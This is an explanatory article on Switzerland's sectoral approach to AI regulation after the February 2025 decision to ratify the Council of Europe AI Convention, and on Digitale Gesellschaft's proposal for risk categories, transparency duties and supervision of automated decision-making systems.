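# Digitale Gesellschaft and Switzerland's sectoral approach to AI regulation

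## What did Switzerland decide in February 2025, and who is Digitale Gesellschaft?

Switzerland has no general law on artificial intelligence. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, the seven-member national government, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI (the AI Convention) and to make the necessary changes to Swiss law sector by sector where possible. Digitale Gesellschaft, a Swiss association for fundamental rights in the digital sphere, has argued since 2022 for a single legal framework covering every field, with common risk categories and a state supervisory authority.

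Sommer, Lünenburger and colleagues (2024) set out the current version of the association's proposal in *Positionspapier zur Regulierung von automatisierten Entscheidungssystemen*, five months before the Federal Council's decision. They write about automated decision-making systems (ADM systems), meaning software or processes that automate, support or replace human decisions. They avoid the term "AI" because people disagree about what it covers. They leave open whether the framework would need a separate act.

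### The association

Digitale Gesellschaft ("digital society") is a *Verein*, the ordinary legal form for non-profit associations under the Swiss Civil Code, with its seat in Basel. Its statutes, as of March 2021, define it as a civil-rights and consumer-protection organisation that aims to protect consumers in digital networks and media, strengthen human rights and democracy in the digital age, and promote education and research that serve those ends. It is non-profit and neutral towards political parties and religions. Any person or organisation interested in its purpose may apply to join, and each member has one vote. The statutes also allow it to pursue its aims through any kind of legal proceedings, which matters because it wants associations to have a right to sue over ADM systems.

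Digitale Gesellschaft began in 2011 as a loose network and became a formal association in 2015. It first campaigned on net neutrality and surveillance (the retention of telephone and internet data, and the monitoring of cable traffic), and later on facial recognition, platform regulation and automated decision-making systems. According to *Digitalfonds 2026* (2025), its brochure for prospective funders, the association has 1,200 members, about 150 of them active, and four employees who share 3.4 full-time posts. It describes itself as the largest membership organisation of its kind in German-speaking Switzerland and is still building up its presence in the French-speaking part. One of its goals for 2026 is for the public, politicians and authorities to see it as a relevant voice on AI regulation, which suggests that it did not yet take this for granted.

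Volunteers do most of the policy work, in about 70 expert groups that a small office supports. The groups draft the association's positions and largely shape its programme. Digitale Gesellschaft stresses that they bring together people from different backgrounds, so a hacker may work on a text with an activist, a politician, a lawyer, a scientist and the head of a start-up. With 150 active members for 70 groups, most groups must be very small or share members. The group on ADM systems seems large by comparison, since the same eleven people worked on both versions of the position paper. One of them, Erik Schönenberger, is also the association's co-managing director.

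The association belongs to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, to the Swiss NGO platform for human rights, and to the national human rights institution. It has had observer status at the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence since 2023, so it knew the AI Convention firsthand. It is one of a small circle of Swiss groups working on AI policy. The participant list in the Swiss Federal Administration's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), a workshop on putting the Convention into Swiss law, includes Digitale Gesellschaft alongside AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of algorithms, the think tank Pour Demain, and the associations CH++ and Opendata.ch. Business participants outnumbered these groups and included economiesuisse (the umbrella body of Swiss business), Google, Microsoft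 and UBS.

### How the government compared its options

In 2019 a federal working group of several ministries concluded that existing law was sufficient in principle, though some fields needed action. The situation then changed with the arrival of generative AI, the AI Convention and the European Union's AI Act of 2024. On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council instructed the ministry responsible for communications and the foreign ministry to compare possible approaches to regulating AI by the end of 2024. They were to start from existing Swiss law, look for solutions compatible with both the Convention and the AI Act, and pay special attention to fundamental rights.

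The Federal Council based its decision on the *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), an overview report by the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM, or OFCOM in English). The report draws on studies of Swiss law, of planned changes in individual sectors and of AI rules in twenty countries. It assesses each approach against three aims: strengthening Switzerland as a location for innovation, protecting fundamental rights, including economic freedom, and building public trust in AI.

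The least demanding approach was to carry on as before. Each federal office would amend the laws in its own field when it saw a need, nobody would coordinate the work across fields, and Switzerland would not ratify the Convention. BAKOM expected this to cost least and leave business the most room. But it expected gaps and contradictions on problems that every sector shares, such as whether people can understand how a system reached a decision, and it warned that protection of fundamental rights might come too late or not go far enough. The federal offices it surveyed generally wanted to handle shared problems uniformly. BAKOM concluded that a purely sectoral course could meet the three aims only with difficulty.

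Ratifying the AI Convention was the middle option, and BAKOM outlined a minimal and a more ambitious version of it. Both would continue sectoral work, with some federal coordination. In the minimal version, the state would carry most of the duties. It might have to list its AI systems in a public register, and the duty to assess risks could apply only to public bodies and a limited group of companies. Existing authorities, such as the financial-market supervisor and the data protection commissioner, would monitor compliance, with powers to investigate but not, for example, to impose sanctions under the new rules. The existing duty to inform people about fully automated decisions could also extend to partly automated ones. The ambitious version would put similar duties on companies and the state and strengthen the law against discrimination by private parties. It could also let supervisors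 decide cases and impose sanctions.

The most far-reaching approach was to ratify the Convention and add a Swiss product law modelled on the AI Act, with risk levels and detailed duties for providers and users of AI systems. It was attractive because it could help Swiss exporters. Switzerland and the EU recognise each other's product checks under an agreement that covers about two thirds of their trade in industrial goods, and the AI Act affects 12 of the agreement's 20 product sectors. Exporters would gain only if the EU agreed to extend that agreement to AI, which BAKOM thought possible in 2028 at the earliest, but the duties would apply even without such a deal. Businesses had no common position, but most of the companies and groups that spoke to the administration were critical of adopting the AI Act in full, largely because they feared bureaucracy, and economiesuisse opposed a law on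 the EU model.

### What the Federal Council decided

The Federal Council took the middle course. As OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises it, the decision has four parts:

- Switzerland will ratify the AI Convention and incorporate it into Swiss law.
- Where this requires changes to legislation, the changes should be as sector-specific as possible.
- General rules across sectors are limited to key areas relevant to fundamental rights, such as data protection.
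- Measures without legal force, such as industry standards, guidelines and voluntary commitments, will supplement the legislation.

The reasons given are the overview report's three aims: innovation, fundamental rights and trust. Work on rules for particular sectors, including healthcare and transport, is also continuing, as the Swiss Federal Council announced that day in *AI regulation* (2025).

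The law firm Bär & Karrer titled its note on the decision *No Swiss AI Act* (2025), which is accurate in that the government declined to copy the EU's law. But the plan is not purely sectoral. BAKOM had advised that a purely sectoral approach could hardly meet the government's aims, and it considered some cross-sector measures necessary for any ratification, even a minimal one. The draft law is to contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, none of which belongs to a single sector. BAKOM treated whether to put such rules in existing laws or a new one as a matter of drafting technique, to be settled later. The dispute with Digitale Gesellschaft is therefore about how extensive the cross-sector rules should be and whom they should bind.

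On that second point, datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)* reports that the Federal Council said the rules will mainly affect state bodies, and private bodies whose activity may touch on fundamental rights. This puts the plan closer to BAKOM's minimal version than to the ambitious one, although the wording allows either.

### What the AI Convention requires

Switzerland chaired the 57-country negotiations on the Convention, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Its purpose is to keep the use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. Most of its articles require each state to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures but let the state choose them. The table compares the most relevant articles (Council of Europe, 2024) with the government's view of Swiss law.

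| Article | What each state must provide for | Swiss law, as BAKOM assessed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8, transparency and oversight | Requirements suited to the context and the risk, including ways to identify AI-generated content | Rules exist but fall short |
| 9, accountability | Responsibility for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law | More transparency would make the existing rules work better |
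| 10, equality and non-discrimination | Respect for equality and for the ban on discrimination, and measures to overcome inequalities | The constitution binds the state; the law covers private discrimination only in fragments |
| 14, remedies | Enough information for affected people to contest a decision, and an authority to which they can complain | Rules exist but fall short |
| 15, procedural safeguards | Effective guarantees where a system significantly affects human rights; notice, where appropriate, that one is dealing with a machine | Rules exist but fall short |
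| 16, risk and impact management | Repeated assessment, monitoring and documentation of risks; tests before first use where appropriate | Only isolated rules, such as impact assessments under data protection law |
| 26, oversight | One or more independent mechanisms with the necessary powers, expertise and resources | No corresponding rule |

The last two rows call for the most new law, and the Convention leaves much open in both. Measures under Article 16 may vary with the severity and probability of the harm, and states can meet Article 26 through existing authorities or a new one. The Convention bans no use of AI. Article 16 only requires each state to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

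The Convention binds private companies less strictly than the state. Article 3 requires states to apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private activity, a state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and declare whether it will do so by applying the Convention's own principles and duties or by other means. The treaty excludes national defence and largely exempts research on systems not yet in use, and states need not apply it to the protection of national security.

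BAKOM interprets the Convention as applying to Swiss companies only where fundamental rights have horizontal effect. Fundamental rights primarily protect people against the state, but they have horizontal effect when they also apply between private parties, either directly or through an ordinary statute. BAKOM added that business self-regulation would probably not be enough to meet the Convention's goals without state action.

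As Bär & Karrer point out, the treaty is also not self-executing, meaning that it does not directly bind private parties or give anyone a claim in court. A job applicant rejected by a company's software, for example, could sue only under a Swiss statute. Much therefore depends on the implementing law, for both Digitale Gesellschaft and business.

### Signature, consultation and timetable

Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, signed the Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025. This brought the number of signatories to 15 (Council of Europe, 2025). The signature does not yet bind Switzerland to the treaty's duties. Ratification requires a consultation on the draft, a formal proposal from the Federal Council to parliament and parliament's approval, after which opponents can collect signatures to force a popular vote.

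In a consultation (*Vernehmlassung*), the government publishes a draft law with an explanatory report and invites the cantons, parties and interest groups to comment, though anyone may do so. The administration evaluates the responses, and the Federal Council can revise the draft before it goes to parliament. This lets a small association with few resources influence a text while the government can still change it without embarrassment. The possibility of a referendum gives the comments some weight, because a group that the government ignores may later help to defeat the law. Digitale Gesellschaft, for example, counts the 2019 referendum against the law on electronic identity among its milestones. Voters rejected that law in 2021 and accepted a revised one in 2025.

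The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for sending the justice ministry's bill out for consultation. The plan for the non-binding measures was due by then too. OFCOM now expects the consultation on the bill in spring 2027.

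## What rules does Digitale Gesellschaft propose?

Digitale Gesellschaft wants whoever uses an ADM system to assign it to one of three risk categories. Operators of low-risk systems would have almost no duties, operators of high-risk systems would have to disclose how they work, and the law would ban systems with an unacceptable risk. A supervisory authority and the courts would punish operators who chose too low a category, but nobody would approve the classification in advance.

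### How the proposal developed

The association finished version 1.0 of its position paper in February 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. The English edition, *Position of the Digital Society on the Regulation of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Sommer, Geppert and colleagues, 2023), calls for a separate law on automated decision-making, or at least substantial extensions of existing laws.

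Digitale Gesellschaft then signed a short list of demands, *Zivilgesellschaftliche Grundsatzforderungen zur Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz und automatisierten Entscheidungssystemen*, with Pour Demain, AlgorithmWatch CH, CH++ and opendata.ch. The five organisations published it on 30 November 2023, eight days after the Federal Council ordered its comparison of regulatory approaches. They complained that Switzerland seemed to be waiting for foreign rules that it would then have to follow. They called for clear bans on especially dangerous uses, such as biometric mass surveillance in public places, and for public registers and impact assessments for systems in public administration. They did not mention risk categories or self-declaration, so the joint text supports the association's aims more than its mechanism.

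The five also opposed simply copying the AI Act. They accepted that it would bring important protections, but thought it only partly suited Switzerland because the EU had designed it to harmonise rules across its internal market. They wanted the country to work out its own position, review its existing laws and write a framework that does not depend on particular technologies. The AI Act's purpose is a weak argument against its content, since a rule written for a common market may protect people just as well outside it. It works better as a procedural argument that the Swiss should decide for themselves what they want to protect.

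Version 2.0 followed in September 2024. According to its table of changes, the main revisions were these:

- The scope now includes nudging, meaning small influences on people's choices, if the decisions add up to an effect on society.
- A list of protection goals replaces the older chapter on "health, safety and fundamental rights", and the text defines risk.
- A new passage promises legal certainty to companies that classify their systems carefully.
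- The text discusses impact assessments and requires operators to document their classification.
- It explains the reversed burden of proof in more detail.
- The appendix on feedback loops is gone, as is a comparison of the supervisory authority with FINMA, the financial-market supervisor.

The table records only a new title for the chapter "An Automated Decision-Making Systems act", now "A regulatory proposal for ADM systems", but the order of the chapter's demands also changed. The association now asks first for a substantial extension of existing laws, and for a separate act only if that proves advantageous. It was still circulating this version in March 2026, when it posted a French translation, *Position sur la réglementation des systèmes décisionnels automatisés* by Sommer, Lünenburger and colleagues (2024).

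### Which systems the rules would cover

A hypothetical municipality buys software that evaluates each application for social assistance and recommends approval or refusal. A caseworker signs the decision. Sommer and colleagues use eligibility assessments in social services as one of their examples.

The office first has to establish whether it is using an ADM system. The definition comes from a recommendation to New York City by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. It depends on what a system does to people, regardless of the technology inside. To keep the rules from covering nearly every computer program, Sommer and colleagues add two conditions. People must be able to recognise the decision as a single, separate decision, and it must affect someone's freedoms, life, health, or economic or social situation. A refusal of social assistance clearly meets both.

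The proposed rules would apply even when a caseworker signs the decision, because the definition includes systems that only support a human decision. Digitale Gesellschaft would also extend the existing duty to give notice of fully automated decisions to partly automated ones, by deleting the word "exclusively" from Article 21 of the Data Protection Act.

### How to measure the risk

The office then considers what could go wrong. The association's seven protection goals come from its own data protection concept of 2023:

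- protection against manipulation
- protection against discrimination
- protection against surveillance, and a right to anonymity
- protection of health and of people's chances in life
- transparency and care
- a right to be forgotten
- protection of an open society and free democracy

Several of these matter to the municipality. Software trained on past decisions may repeat old discrimination, and a wrong refusal can damage someone's chances in life. The right to be forgotten raises the question of how long an old debt or sanction may count against an applicant. Sommer and colleagues also cite the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which the authorities wrongly reclaimed money from thousands of families, partly because they treated multiple nationality as a sign of fraud.

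The paper defines risk in a short formula:

risk = extent of damage × probability of damage

They suggest that one way to estimate the probability is to ask how likely a problem is to arise and how likely someone is to correct it before it does harm. Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusal for 4 in 100 eligible applicants, and caseworkers catch three out of four of these errors. The probability of harm is 0.04 × 0.25, or 1 in 100. If the caseworkers stop questioning the software, the probability rises to 4 in 100, even though the software hasn't changed. How serious the harm is depends partly on whether the office can repair it, for instance by paying the money later.

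The formula can guide thinking but cannot determine a risk category by itself. Sommer and colleagues give no scale for comparing harms such as discrimination and lost anonymity, and no threshold between low and high risk. They leave the decision tree to the legislature.

Digitale Gesellschaft lists eight factors to consider, most of them adapted from Article 7 of the AI Act: the system's purpose, how widely it is used, harm already known, the possible scale of harm, whether people can avoid the system, how vulnerable they are in relation to its operator, whether its results can be reversed, and whether feedback loops could arise. The 2022 version used predictive policing to explain feedback loops. Software sends more police to areas with many recorded crimes, the police record more crimes there because more of them are looking, and the software then sends even more police.

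A system can move into a lower category if people can avoid it without special knowledge or any disadvantage, or if they can have its effects undone promptly and know they have this option. Operators must also consider foreseeable misuse. For example, an employer might analyse staff messages to improve cooperation and later use the results to monitor individual employees.

Some risks only show up across a whole population. A personalised political advertisement may hardly affect the person who sees it, but millions of them can influence an election. The association therefore wants operators to assess the risk to society separately.

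### The three categories

| Category | Test | Examples | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low risk to society, and little or no risk to the protection goals for individuals | Checking food packaging, forecasting pollen | A short written reason for the classification |
| High | High risk to society or to the protection goals for individuals | News feeds, search engines, selection of job applicants, eligibility for social services | Duties of care and transparency |
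| Unacceptable | Unacceptable risk to society or individuals, or serious and irreversible effects | Biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, asylum and court decisions, surveillance of employees and pupils | Ban |

The English translation of *Position Paper on the Regulation of Automated Decision-Making Systems* by Sommer, Lünenburger and colleagues (2024) includes in the high-risk category systems that are a high risk "for the company". This is a mistranslation of *Gesellschaft*, which can mean either company or society and here means society.

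The municipality's software is high-risk because applicants are usually vulnerable, cannot avoid the system, and can rarely get a wrong decision corrected without complicated and expensive legal action. Sommer and colleagues also doubt whether automation makes sense here. They cite Swiss research suggesting that spending more staff time on each case lowers the total cost of social assistance.

The border between high and unacceptable risk is less clear. Medical diagnosis software would be unacceptable because its errors can be serious and irreversible, but it drops to high risk if a professional makes the final decision. Software for asylum, probation and court decisions would remain unacceptable even when it only supports a human. Digitale Gesellschaft argues that such decisions are not revisable and often cannot be checked. Yet people can appeal against asylum decisions and judgments, as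 they can against a refusal of social assistance. The severity of a wrong decision would be a better reason for the difference. Sommer and colleagues also warn that professionals may come to accept a system's suggestions without question, which weakens the case for relying on a professional's final decision in medicine too.

### Context or lists?

The association regards its categories as compatible with the AI Act, which also sorts systems by risk. But the AI Act lists prohibited and high-risk applications, and the association would judge each use by its circumstances. In its example, the law might forbid an employer to use emotion recognition software in job interviews, while an art exhibition could use it because the risk to visitors and society is low. A system's category could also change as technology and society change.

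The example is weaker than it was in 2022, when it appeared in version 1.0. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with medical and safety exceptions. The ban therefore also depends on context, but the legislature chose the contexts in advance. Under the association's scheme, the operator would apply a general test, and a court might disagree years later.

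A list is predictable, but it can miss a harmful use that nobody foresaw, or burden a harmless one. A general test adapts more easily but leaves the operator unsure how it applies. Sommer and colleagues want the supervisory authority to reduce that uncertainty with checklists and worked examples, but the more examples it publishes, the more its guidance will resemble a list. The association does not reject lists altogether, and in the EU debate it joined other EDRi members in asking for longer lists of banned and high-risk uses, with fewer exceptions.

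### Self-declaration and impact assessments

The municipality itself classifies the system, and it remains responsible even if a company built the software. For a high-risk system it needs a systematic analysis, which can be part of an existing risk-management process. It must repeat the review periodically, especially if the system keeps learning. The association would limit compulsory certification to private products with a specific, easily standardised purpose, such as automatic defibrillators. It fears operators would otherwise pass their accountability on to the certifiers.

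Every operator of a high-risk system, public or private, would have to provide:

- a notice that it uses an ADM system
- a short description of the system's purpose and possible outputs
- information on where the data come from and which characteristics of a person or case the system uses, such as age or postcode

The data should be accurate and representative, unless the operator has altered them for a useful purpose such as preventing discrimination. Operators should not use illegally obtained data, and they must disclose when they use the output of another ADM system.

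Public bodies would also have to publish the system's coefficients, the numbers it uses to turn data into a result. If the data are not personal, public bodies should publish them too. The municipality's records are personal, so it would have to train the software on synthetic data, artificial records that share the relevant properties of the real ones but describe no real person. It would then publish these records with the coefficients. If that took disproportionate effort, or if outsiders could work out personal data from the coefficients, the municipality could keep both secret but would have to give the supervisory authority and qualifying associations access.

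According to the paper's own glossary, synthetic data can fail to reflect properties that their makers did not consider. For example, if the makers did not preserve the link between disability and past refusals, outside researchers could not use the published records to check whether the office had treated disabled applicants unfairly.

The association's own proposal differs most clearly from the joint demands on impact assessments, in which an operator studies a system's possible consequences and how to reduce the risks. In 2023 the five organisations named such assessments as one way for public bodies to make their systems understandable to the public. Ten months later, Sommer and colleagues called them useful support but saw "no direct advantage" in making them compulsory, and made no exception for public bodies.

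The two positions are closer than they look. The joint text gives impact assessments as an example of what public bodies could do, and the "systematic analysis" that the association requires for high-risk systems may cover much of the same ground. But Sommer and colleagues do not say what this analysis must contain or whether anyone outside the office may read it. A municipality could therefore complete it without considering how a wrong refusal affects a family.

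AlgorithmWatch has gone further than Digitale Gesellschaft with *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector*, a practical assessment tool for public authorities that it revised in December 2025. The AI Convention also requires risk and impact management, and BAKOM's *Analyse juridique de base dans le cadre de l'état des lieux* found that Swiss law seems to need additions in this area. On this point, the association may therefore be asking for less than Switzerland will need to ratify the convention.

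### Supervision, penalties and lawsuits

The supervisory authority would be independent, with its own budget and staff from law, technology and the social sciences. Sommer and colleagues now compare it with the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner. It would advise operators, collect complaints, demand access to systems, issue orders and impose penalties. Those affected could challenge its decisions in court. It would be responsible for federal, cantonal and municipal bodies. The paper does not settle how this would fit with the cantons' powers, but it suggests the authority could always take part in cantonal proceedings.

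Penalties would fall on organisations, because the association thinks misclassification is usually an organisational failure and does not want companies to blame individual employees. The amount would depend on turnover and be high enough that companies could not treat it as a normal business expense. Negligence would be punishable, but operators who classified their systems carefully and in good faith would not be penalised. The paper suggests no percentage or maximum.

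Fines based on turnover suit companies better than public bodies. Sommer and colleagues want the same sanctions to be possible against both in principle, but a municipality has no turnover in the ordinary sense, and its taxpayers would pay the fine. For public bodies, orders to correct or switch off the system would probably matter more than fines.

A refused applicant could sue or file a complaint, alone or with others in a class action. Associations that are active throughout Switzerland and have a suitable purpose in their statutes could do the same without being personally affected. Digitale Gesellschaft would presumably hope to qualify. In cases against companies, associations could receive part of the penalty to cover their expenses. This would help small organisations afford lawsuits but also give them a financial interest in the outcome.

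Once a court admits a case, the burden of proof would shift to the operator, which would have to show that it had chosen the right category and met its duties. The association argues that trade secrets usually prevent outsiders from obtaining the evidence, and that the shift is a fair return for trusting operators to classify their own systems. The operator could then seek compensation from its supplier.

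Sommer and colleagues describe an accusation as justified if a court agrees to hear the case. But Swiss civil courts decide this on formal grounds, such as jurisdiction, without first assessing whether the claim is plausible. A weak claim could therefore force a company to defend its classification in full. Requiring some initial evidence of harm would address this, but it would also make it harder for people with little information to sue.

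All of this depends on someone noticing that a classification is wrong. Suppose the municipality had declared its software low-risk because a caseworker signs every decision. It would not have to tell applicants about it, since that duty applies only to high-risk systems. The proposed change to Article 21 would not apply either, because the federal Data Protection Act covers companies and federal bodies but not municipalities, which come under cantonal law. The authority would check the system only if it had sufficient grounds for suspicion.

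Sommer and colleagues expect questionable systems to become known quickly. They offer no evidence for this, and elsewhere in the paper they write that the effects of ADM systems often stay hidden until late and that operators have no interest in disclosure. Heavy penalties can make up for poor detection only to a degree. If a company saves 100,000 francs by choosing too low a category and has a 1 in 20 chance of being caught, the fine must exceed 2 million francs to make cheating unprofitable on average.

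A public register that included low-risk systems would make detection easier. The joint demands call for registers in public administration, but the position paper does not. The idea has had some political support. ITSL (2024), a centre for technology and law at the University of Zurich, pointed to two proposals in the National Council, from 2021 and 2023, for a public list of the federal administration's ADM systems. Such a list would still leave out the municipality's software and every system that companies use.

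## Why does it object to regulating sector by sector, and what is the reply?

Digitale Gesellschaft expects ADM systems to cause the same problems in every field: people do not learn that software helped to decide about them, and laws applied one case at a time miss harm that is spread across many people. The government replies that existing law already covers AI and that its plan includes some general rules. There is no known statement by the association on the February 2025 decision, so the objection described here comes from its earlier writing, mainly the position paper of September 2024.

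### Does it want a separate act?

A new act would be justified only if it proved better than expanding existing laws. Sommer and colleagues accept that those laws can apply to ADM systems with some modifications. For example, data protection law can govern the use of personal data, and labour law already prohibits employers from systematically monitoring staff behaviour. They would put product liability for software and protection against hacking into a general IT security law, and let each economic sector choose the most effective way to meet the common protection goals. The association therefore does not object to sector rules as such, but it wants a common framework underneath them.

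It sees two possible advantages in a separate act. If parliament amends many laws, they all need the same definitions, categories and understanding of risk. And the supervisory authority would hardly fit into any other law.

Sectoral laws do need common definitions. If health law defined an ADM system by its technology and employment law defined it by its effect on people, a hospital that used similar software to rank patients and job applicants might have duties in only one of the two cases. But parliament could put a shared definition of ADM systems in an existing law. When it revised the Data Protection Act in 2020, it defined "profiling" there and adapted other federal laws to the new term in the same package.

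It is harder to decide where to place the authority. The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner already supervises companies in every industry, and parliament could widen this mandate. The Commissioner can currently issue orders but not fines, has no power over cantonal and municipal bodies, and deals only with personal data. Sommer and colleagues point out that some systems, such as automated fact checkers, can favour particular political messages without using personal data at all. Supervising such systems would require a legal basis outside data protection, though not necessarily a new authority.

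The business federation economiesuisse raised a different objection five days after the civil-society groups published their joint demands. It argued in *KI in der Schweiz* (2023) that the law cannot define AI precisely, so regulating it as a technology will fail. Sommer and colleagues avoid the term "AI" for much the same reason. But Digitale Gesellschaft defines systems by their effects and then adds duties, whereas economiesuisse would rely on existing technology-neutral law.

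The difficulty of defining AI is therefore an objection to an "AI act" but not to a law on automated decisions. Businesses could still object that a definition based on effects covers too much. A spreadsheet that deducts a point for every year an applicant was out of work might qualify, although few people would call it AI. The association would presumably see this as an advantage, since the applicant loses the job whether or not the tool counts as AI.

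### A job applicant under existing law

A hypothetical company receives 200 applications for a job. Software trained on the company's past hires scores each applicant, and a recruiter reads the 20 highest-scoring applications and picks one person. A woman who spent four years at home with her children ranks 140th and is rejected.

Sommer and colleagues expect recruitment systems trained on historical data to keep disadvantaging women and people with disabilities. They consider such systems high-risk because applicants cannot avoid them and rejection affects their chances in life.

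According to BAKOM's legal analysis, Swiss law applies to AI in full. The rejected applicant does have several rights:

| Law | What it offers her | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data Protection Act, Article 21 | Notice of a fully automated decision, and a review by a person on request | The company can argue that the recruiter decided |
| Data Protection Act, Article 25 | Access to her own data, probably including her score | She must think of asking, and learns nothing about the other applicants |
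| Code of Obligations, Article 328b | The employer may only use data that concern her suitability or are needed for the contract | The company can argue that a gap in her CV concerns her suitability |
| Gender Equality Act | A ban on direct and indirect discrimination in hiring, and written reasons on request | She must sue within three months, and can receive at most three months' salary |

Discrimination in hiring is also hard to prove under the Gender Equality Act. In disputes over pay, promotion or dismissal, an employee only has to make discrimination plausible, and the employer must then disprove it. This rule does not apply to hiring, so the applicant would have to prove that the software puts women at a disadvantage, which is difficult without the scores of the other 199 applicants.

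A job applicant rejected because of their skin colour has less protection, because no comparable statute covers private hiring and they must rely on the general protection of personality. After Switzerland signed the AI Convention, the Federal Commission against Racism (EKR) wrote that concrete legislation on algorithmic discrimination was still missing and increasingly urgent.

So the government is right that the law applies, but the applicant can hardly enforce it. Sommer and colleagues demand transparency partly so that people can use existing laws. BAKOM agrees that those laws need changes, and not only because of the Convention.

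Under the association's transparency rules, the company would have to disclose which characteristics the software uses. If they included "years of uninterrupted employment", the woman would have a reason to suspect discrimination. But the reversed burden of proof would cover only the company's risk classification and its duties of care and transparency, so the company would not have to disprove discrimination. To get compensation, she would still have to claim under the Gender Equality Act, which puts the full burden of proof on her and sets a low maximum for compensation.

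Extending the easier standard of proof to hiring would help her more directly, and the Federal Council's approach allows this kind of targeted change. It would also protect applicants in every industry. The strength of this reply depends largely on whether "sector" means an industry or an area of law. Banking law and health law have little to do with how banks and hospitals choose their staff, but employment law covers hiring at both.

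The drawback of regulating sector by sector is that parliament has to notice the problem in each field. A change to the Gender Equality Act would not help people applying for a flat when the landlord uses software to rank them. The association's framework would cover both fields from the start, if the landlord classified the software correctly.

Some questions are still better left to each field. Sommer and colleagues describe a large grey area between illegal discrimination and perfect fairness, and note that definitions of fairness can contradict each other. Suppose 100 men and 50 women apply, and 40 of the men and 10 of the women meet the requirements. Software that selects exactly these 50 treats all qualified applicants alike, but it selects 40% of the men and only 20% of the women. To make the rates equal, it would have to reject qualified men, accept unqualified women, or both. Parliament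 might reasonably choose one standard for jobs and another for loans or medical tests.

In its overview of existing and planned sector rules, BAKOM found that the sectors face similar problems, particularly opaque decisions, data protection and discrimination, but give them different weight. The similarity is an argument for common rules on notice and access, while the difference in weight favours settling details such as the fairness standard in each field.

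### One word in the Data Protection Act

Article 21 applies to decisions that have legal consequences for people or affect them significantly, but only if the decisions rest "exclusively" on automated processing. The association wants to delete the word "exclusively".

The current duty may already cover part of the hiring example. When the Federal Council proposed the Act in 2017, it explained that a decision is fully automated if no person has assessed the content and decided on that basis. Nobody read the 180 applications with the lowest scores, so the software arguably rejected these applicants without human involvement, and the company should tell them so.

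But if the recruiter glances at all 200 applications and then follows the ranking, the company can say that a person decided, even if the result is the same. Employers can therefore escape the duty with a quick check by someone who may have neither the time nor the confidence to overrule the software.

Deleting the word would extend other rights along with the duty to give notice, because they depend on the same definition. Article 21 also lets people state their point of view and ask for a person to review the decision, and the right of access in Article 25 includes the logic behind an automated decision. Without the word, the woman in the example could ask how the software reached her score, which would be more useful to her than just being told that the company used it.

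The change as drafted is probably too simple. Without "exclusively", the Act would not specify how much the software must contribute to a decision. A recruiter who searches a folder of CVs for the word "Python" also uses automated processing. Parliament would need to add a threshold, such as requiring that the output substantially influenced the decision.

Deleting one word would also expose many more HR managers to criminal penalties, which the association wants to avoid. Under Article 60 of the Act, private individuals who intentionally fail to give this notice face a fine of up to 250,000 francs. To satisfy the association, Parliament would have to change Article 60 as well.

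The government may well meet the association's demand in some form, since even BAKOM's minimal version of ratification allowed for it. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*, the plan as of October 2026 still includes general rules on data protection and transparency. None of this would require a separate act.

### Harm that no single case reveals

Sommer and colleagues also criticise Swiss law for focusing on individual cases. They argue that many effects of ADM systems only become visible when someone combines the experiences of many people.

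For another example, suppose 300 companies use the same hiring software, each has 200 applicants, and a hidden bias unfairly denies 1 in 100 of them an interview. Each company wrongly turns away two people, too few to distinguish from chance, but together the companies turn away 600. None of the 600 has much reason to suspect the software, and for most of them a lawsuit would not be worth the trouble. Finding the bias would require data from many companies at once.

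An authority for a single industry would be poorly placed to do this, since the companies might include banks, hospitals and supermarkets. The data protection commissioner could do it in principle. The Federal Council's plan includes rules on supervision, which could prevent the gap if they give an authority the job of looking across industries and the power to demand the data.

Sommer and colleagues see a similar difficulty when systems feed into one another. For example, an unpaid bill might lower someone's credit score, and a landlord's software might then use that score to reject them. Each system might follow the rules of its own sector while nobody is responsible for the combined result. They warn that such chains are hard to understand even if every system in them is transparent. They raise the possibility of banning connections above a certain size, but do not say how size would be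 measured and treat such a ban as a matter for the future. These chains are a good argument for supervision across sectors, but the association does not yet have a workable rule for them.

The law firm Wenger Vieli's *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an* also notes that existing law has hardly any tools against risks that could seriously harm whole societies or economies. It adds that the Federal Council's approach leaves room for rules similar to the EU's risk-based model, possibly including bans. If that is right, the sectoral approach allows Switzerland to deal with harm to society but does not require it to. The government has chosen a separate platform bill for one of the association's main examples, the influence of news feeds and search engines on public opinion.

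The association's own answer is collective legal action. It says that Swiss law rarely provides for this, which is true, but two existing provisions come close to what it wants:

- Article 89 of the Civil Procedure Code lets organisations of national or regional importance sue when someone violates the personality rights of the group they represent.
- Article 7 of the Gender Equality Act lets equality organisations and unions ask a court to establish discrimination if the result would probably affect a considerable number of jobs.

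Victims receive no money under either provision. Parliament was debating general rules on collective redress when the position paper appeared, and Sommer and colleagues called for such rules whatever the outcome.

These provisions weaken the argument for a separate act, because they show that parliament can add a right of action to one law at a time. But an equality organisation would still have to know about the bias to sue the 300 companies. A right of action is of little use without the right to inspect systems, which the association wants to give to qualifying organisations as well as the authority.

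### The case for targeted changes

On the day of the decision, economiesuisse's *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025) welcomed the plan to keep the existing legal framework and adapt it only where necessary. Economiesuisse wants principle-based rules that will still work when the technology changes. Digitale Gesellschaft also wants technology-neutral rules, but the two disagree over who should have to act before anything has gone wrong.

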